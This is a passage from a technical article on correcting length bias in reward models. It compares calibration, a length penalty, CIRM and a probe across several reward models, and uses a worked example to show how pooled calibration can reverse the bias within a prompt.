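| Length penalty | 44.5 / 40.2 | 44.0 / 46.9 | 61.5 / 50.0 | 61.0 / 54.6 |
| Calibration | 39.8 / 47.6 | 43.1 / 47.1 | 59.9 / 55.6 | 60.6 / 51.3 |
| CIRM | 41.9 / 50.1 | 39.5 / 51.2 | 59.2 / 56.6 | 57.8 / 60.5 |

Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by 1 to 5 points, less than in the original experiments. The simple length penalty raised it more in all four settings. Both methods usually lowered the uncorrected win rate, which favours long answers. CIRM raised both win rates in three of the four settings, but the policies' answers stayed within about 2% of their length without correction, so its gains are weak evidence that it reduces length bias. The gains may come from correcting for the other four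 features, or from side effects of fixing the neurons.

### Why calibration can fail within a prompt

Best-of-n compares answers to one prompt, while calibration fits its curve to answers from many prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this difference matters by re-testing calibration and the probe in best-of-64 selection. Several of the researchers had also developed the probe. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. The researchers fitted both corrections on 293 prompts and tested them on 512 others. They built a new probe from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt.

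Calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation across the five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. The next table shows the correlations within prompts and the length-controlled win rate of answers chosen after each correction against those chosen without one.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
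|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt. In three of them, the correlation between score and length was stronger than before. The average absolute correlation across all five models rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, while the probe reduced it to 0.04.

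For example, suppose prompt A asks for a brief explanation and prompt B for an essay, and each has two answers. For either prompt, the reward model adds 0.1 for 100 extra words, but it also gives both answers to prompt B higher scores than the answers to prompt A.

| Prompt | Length (words) | Reward | Fitted reward for length | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
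| A | 200 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 300 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 400 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A straight line through all four points rises by 0.003 per word, mostly because of the difference in scores between the prompts. Subtracting 0.003 per word from the scores brings the pooled correlation to exactly zero. Within each prompt, however, the longer answer used to lead by 0.1 and now trails by 0.2. The bias is now reversed and twice as large, so best-of-n will pick the shorter answer every time.

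Preference data don't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's rewards, and the jump between the prompts may be only a difference in that constant. The model would fit the data equally well if both rewards for prompt B were 0.5 lower. The line would then rise by 0.001 per word, and calibration would remove the within-prompt bias exactly. Calibration can therefore give different results for two reward models that make identical comparisons within every prompt.

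The new probe avoids this problem because every prompt contributes two long answers and two short ones, so anything common to a prompt's answers cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. Calibration could also remove these shared effects by subtracting each prompt's average length and average reward before fitting the curve. In the example, this gives the correct slope of 0.001 per word. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this centring for corrections, though it needs several answers to each prompt.

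On GSM8K, calibration erred in the other direction, raising the within-problem correlations of the four newer models from near zero to between 0.07 and 0.15. This is probably because harder problems get longer solutions and lower rewards, so reward falls with length in the pooled data. Subtracting that trend adds reward for every word. After calibration, the AllenAI model chose a correct solution for 67.9% of problems, down from 71.5%, while the other models changed by less than one point. The probe brought all five correlations to within about 0.01 of zero. It raised DeBERTa's share of correct choices from 32.8% to 36.4% and barely affected the others.

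The results of Shinoda and colleagues fit the same explanation. Without correction, FsfairX scored the longer answer higher in 63% of the pairs it selected for DPO. Calibration lowered this to 42%, reversing the bias so that it favoured shorter answers. On RM-Bench, calibration raised FsfairX's accuracy from 50% to 80% when the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but lowered it from 88% to 60% when the better answer did. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

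A within-prompt correlation near zero doesn't guarantee better choices either. The probe brought the AllenAI model's correlation on AlpacaEval from −0.061 to −0.011, but the answers the model then chose won only 46.2% of comparisons with its original choices, the worst result for either method. Fein and colleagues had found the opposite mismatch when they applied their GSM8K probe to the same model. Its pooled correlation on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.37 to 0.44, which suggests a stronger length bias, even though the probe had closed about three-quarters of the gap in the model's accuracy between long and short correct solutions.
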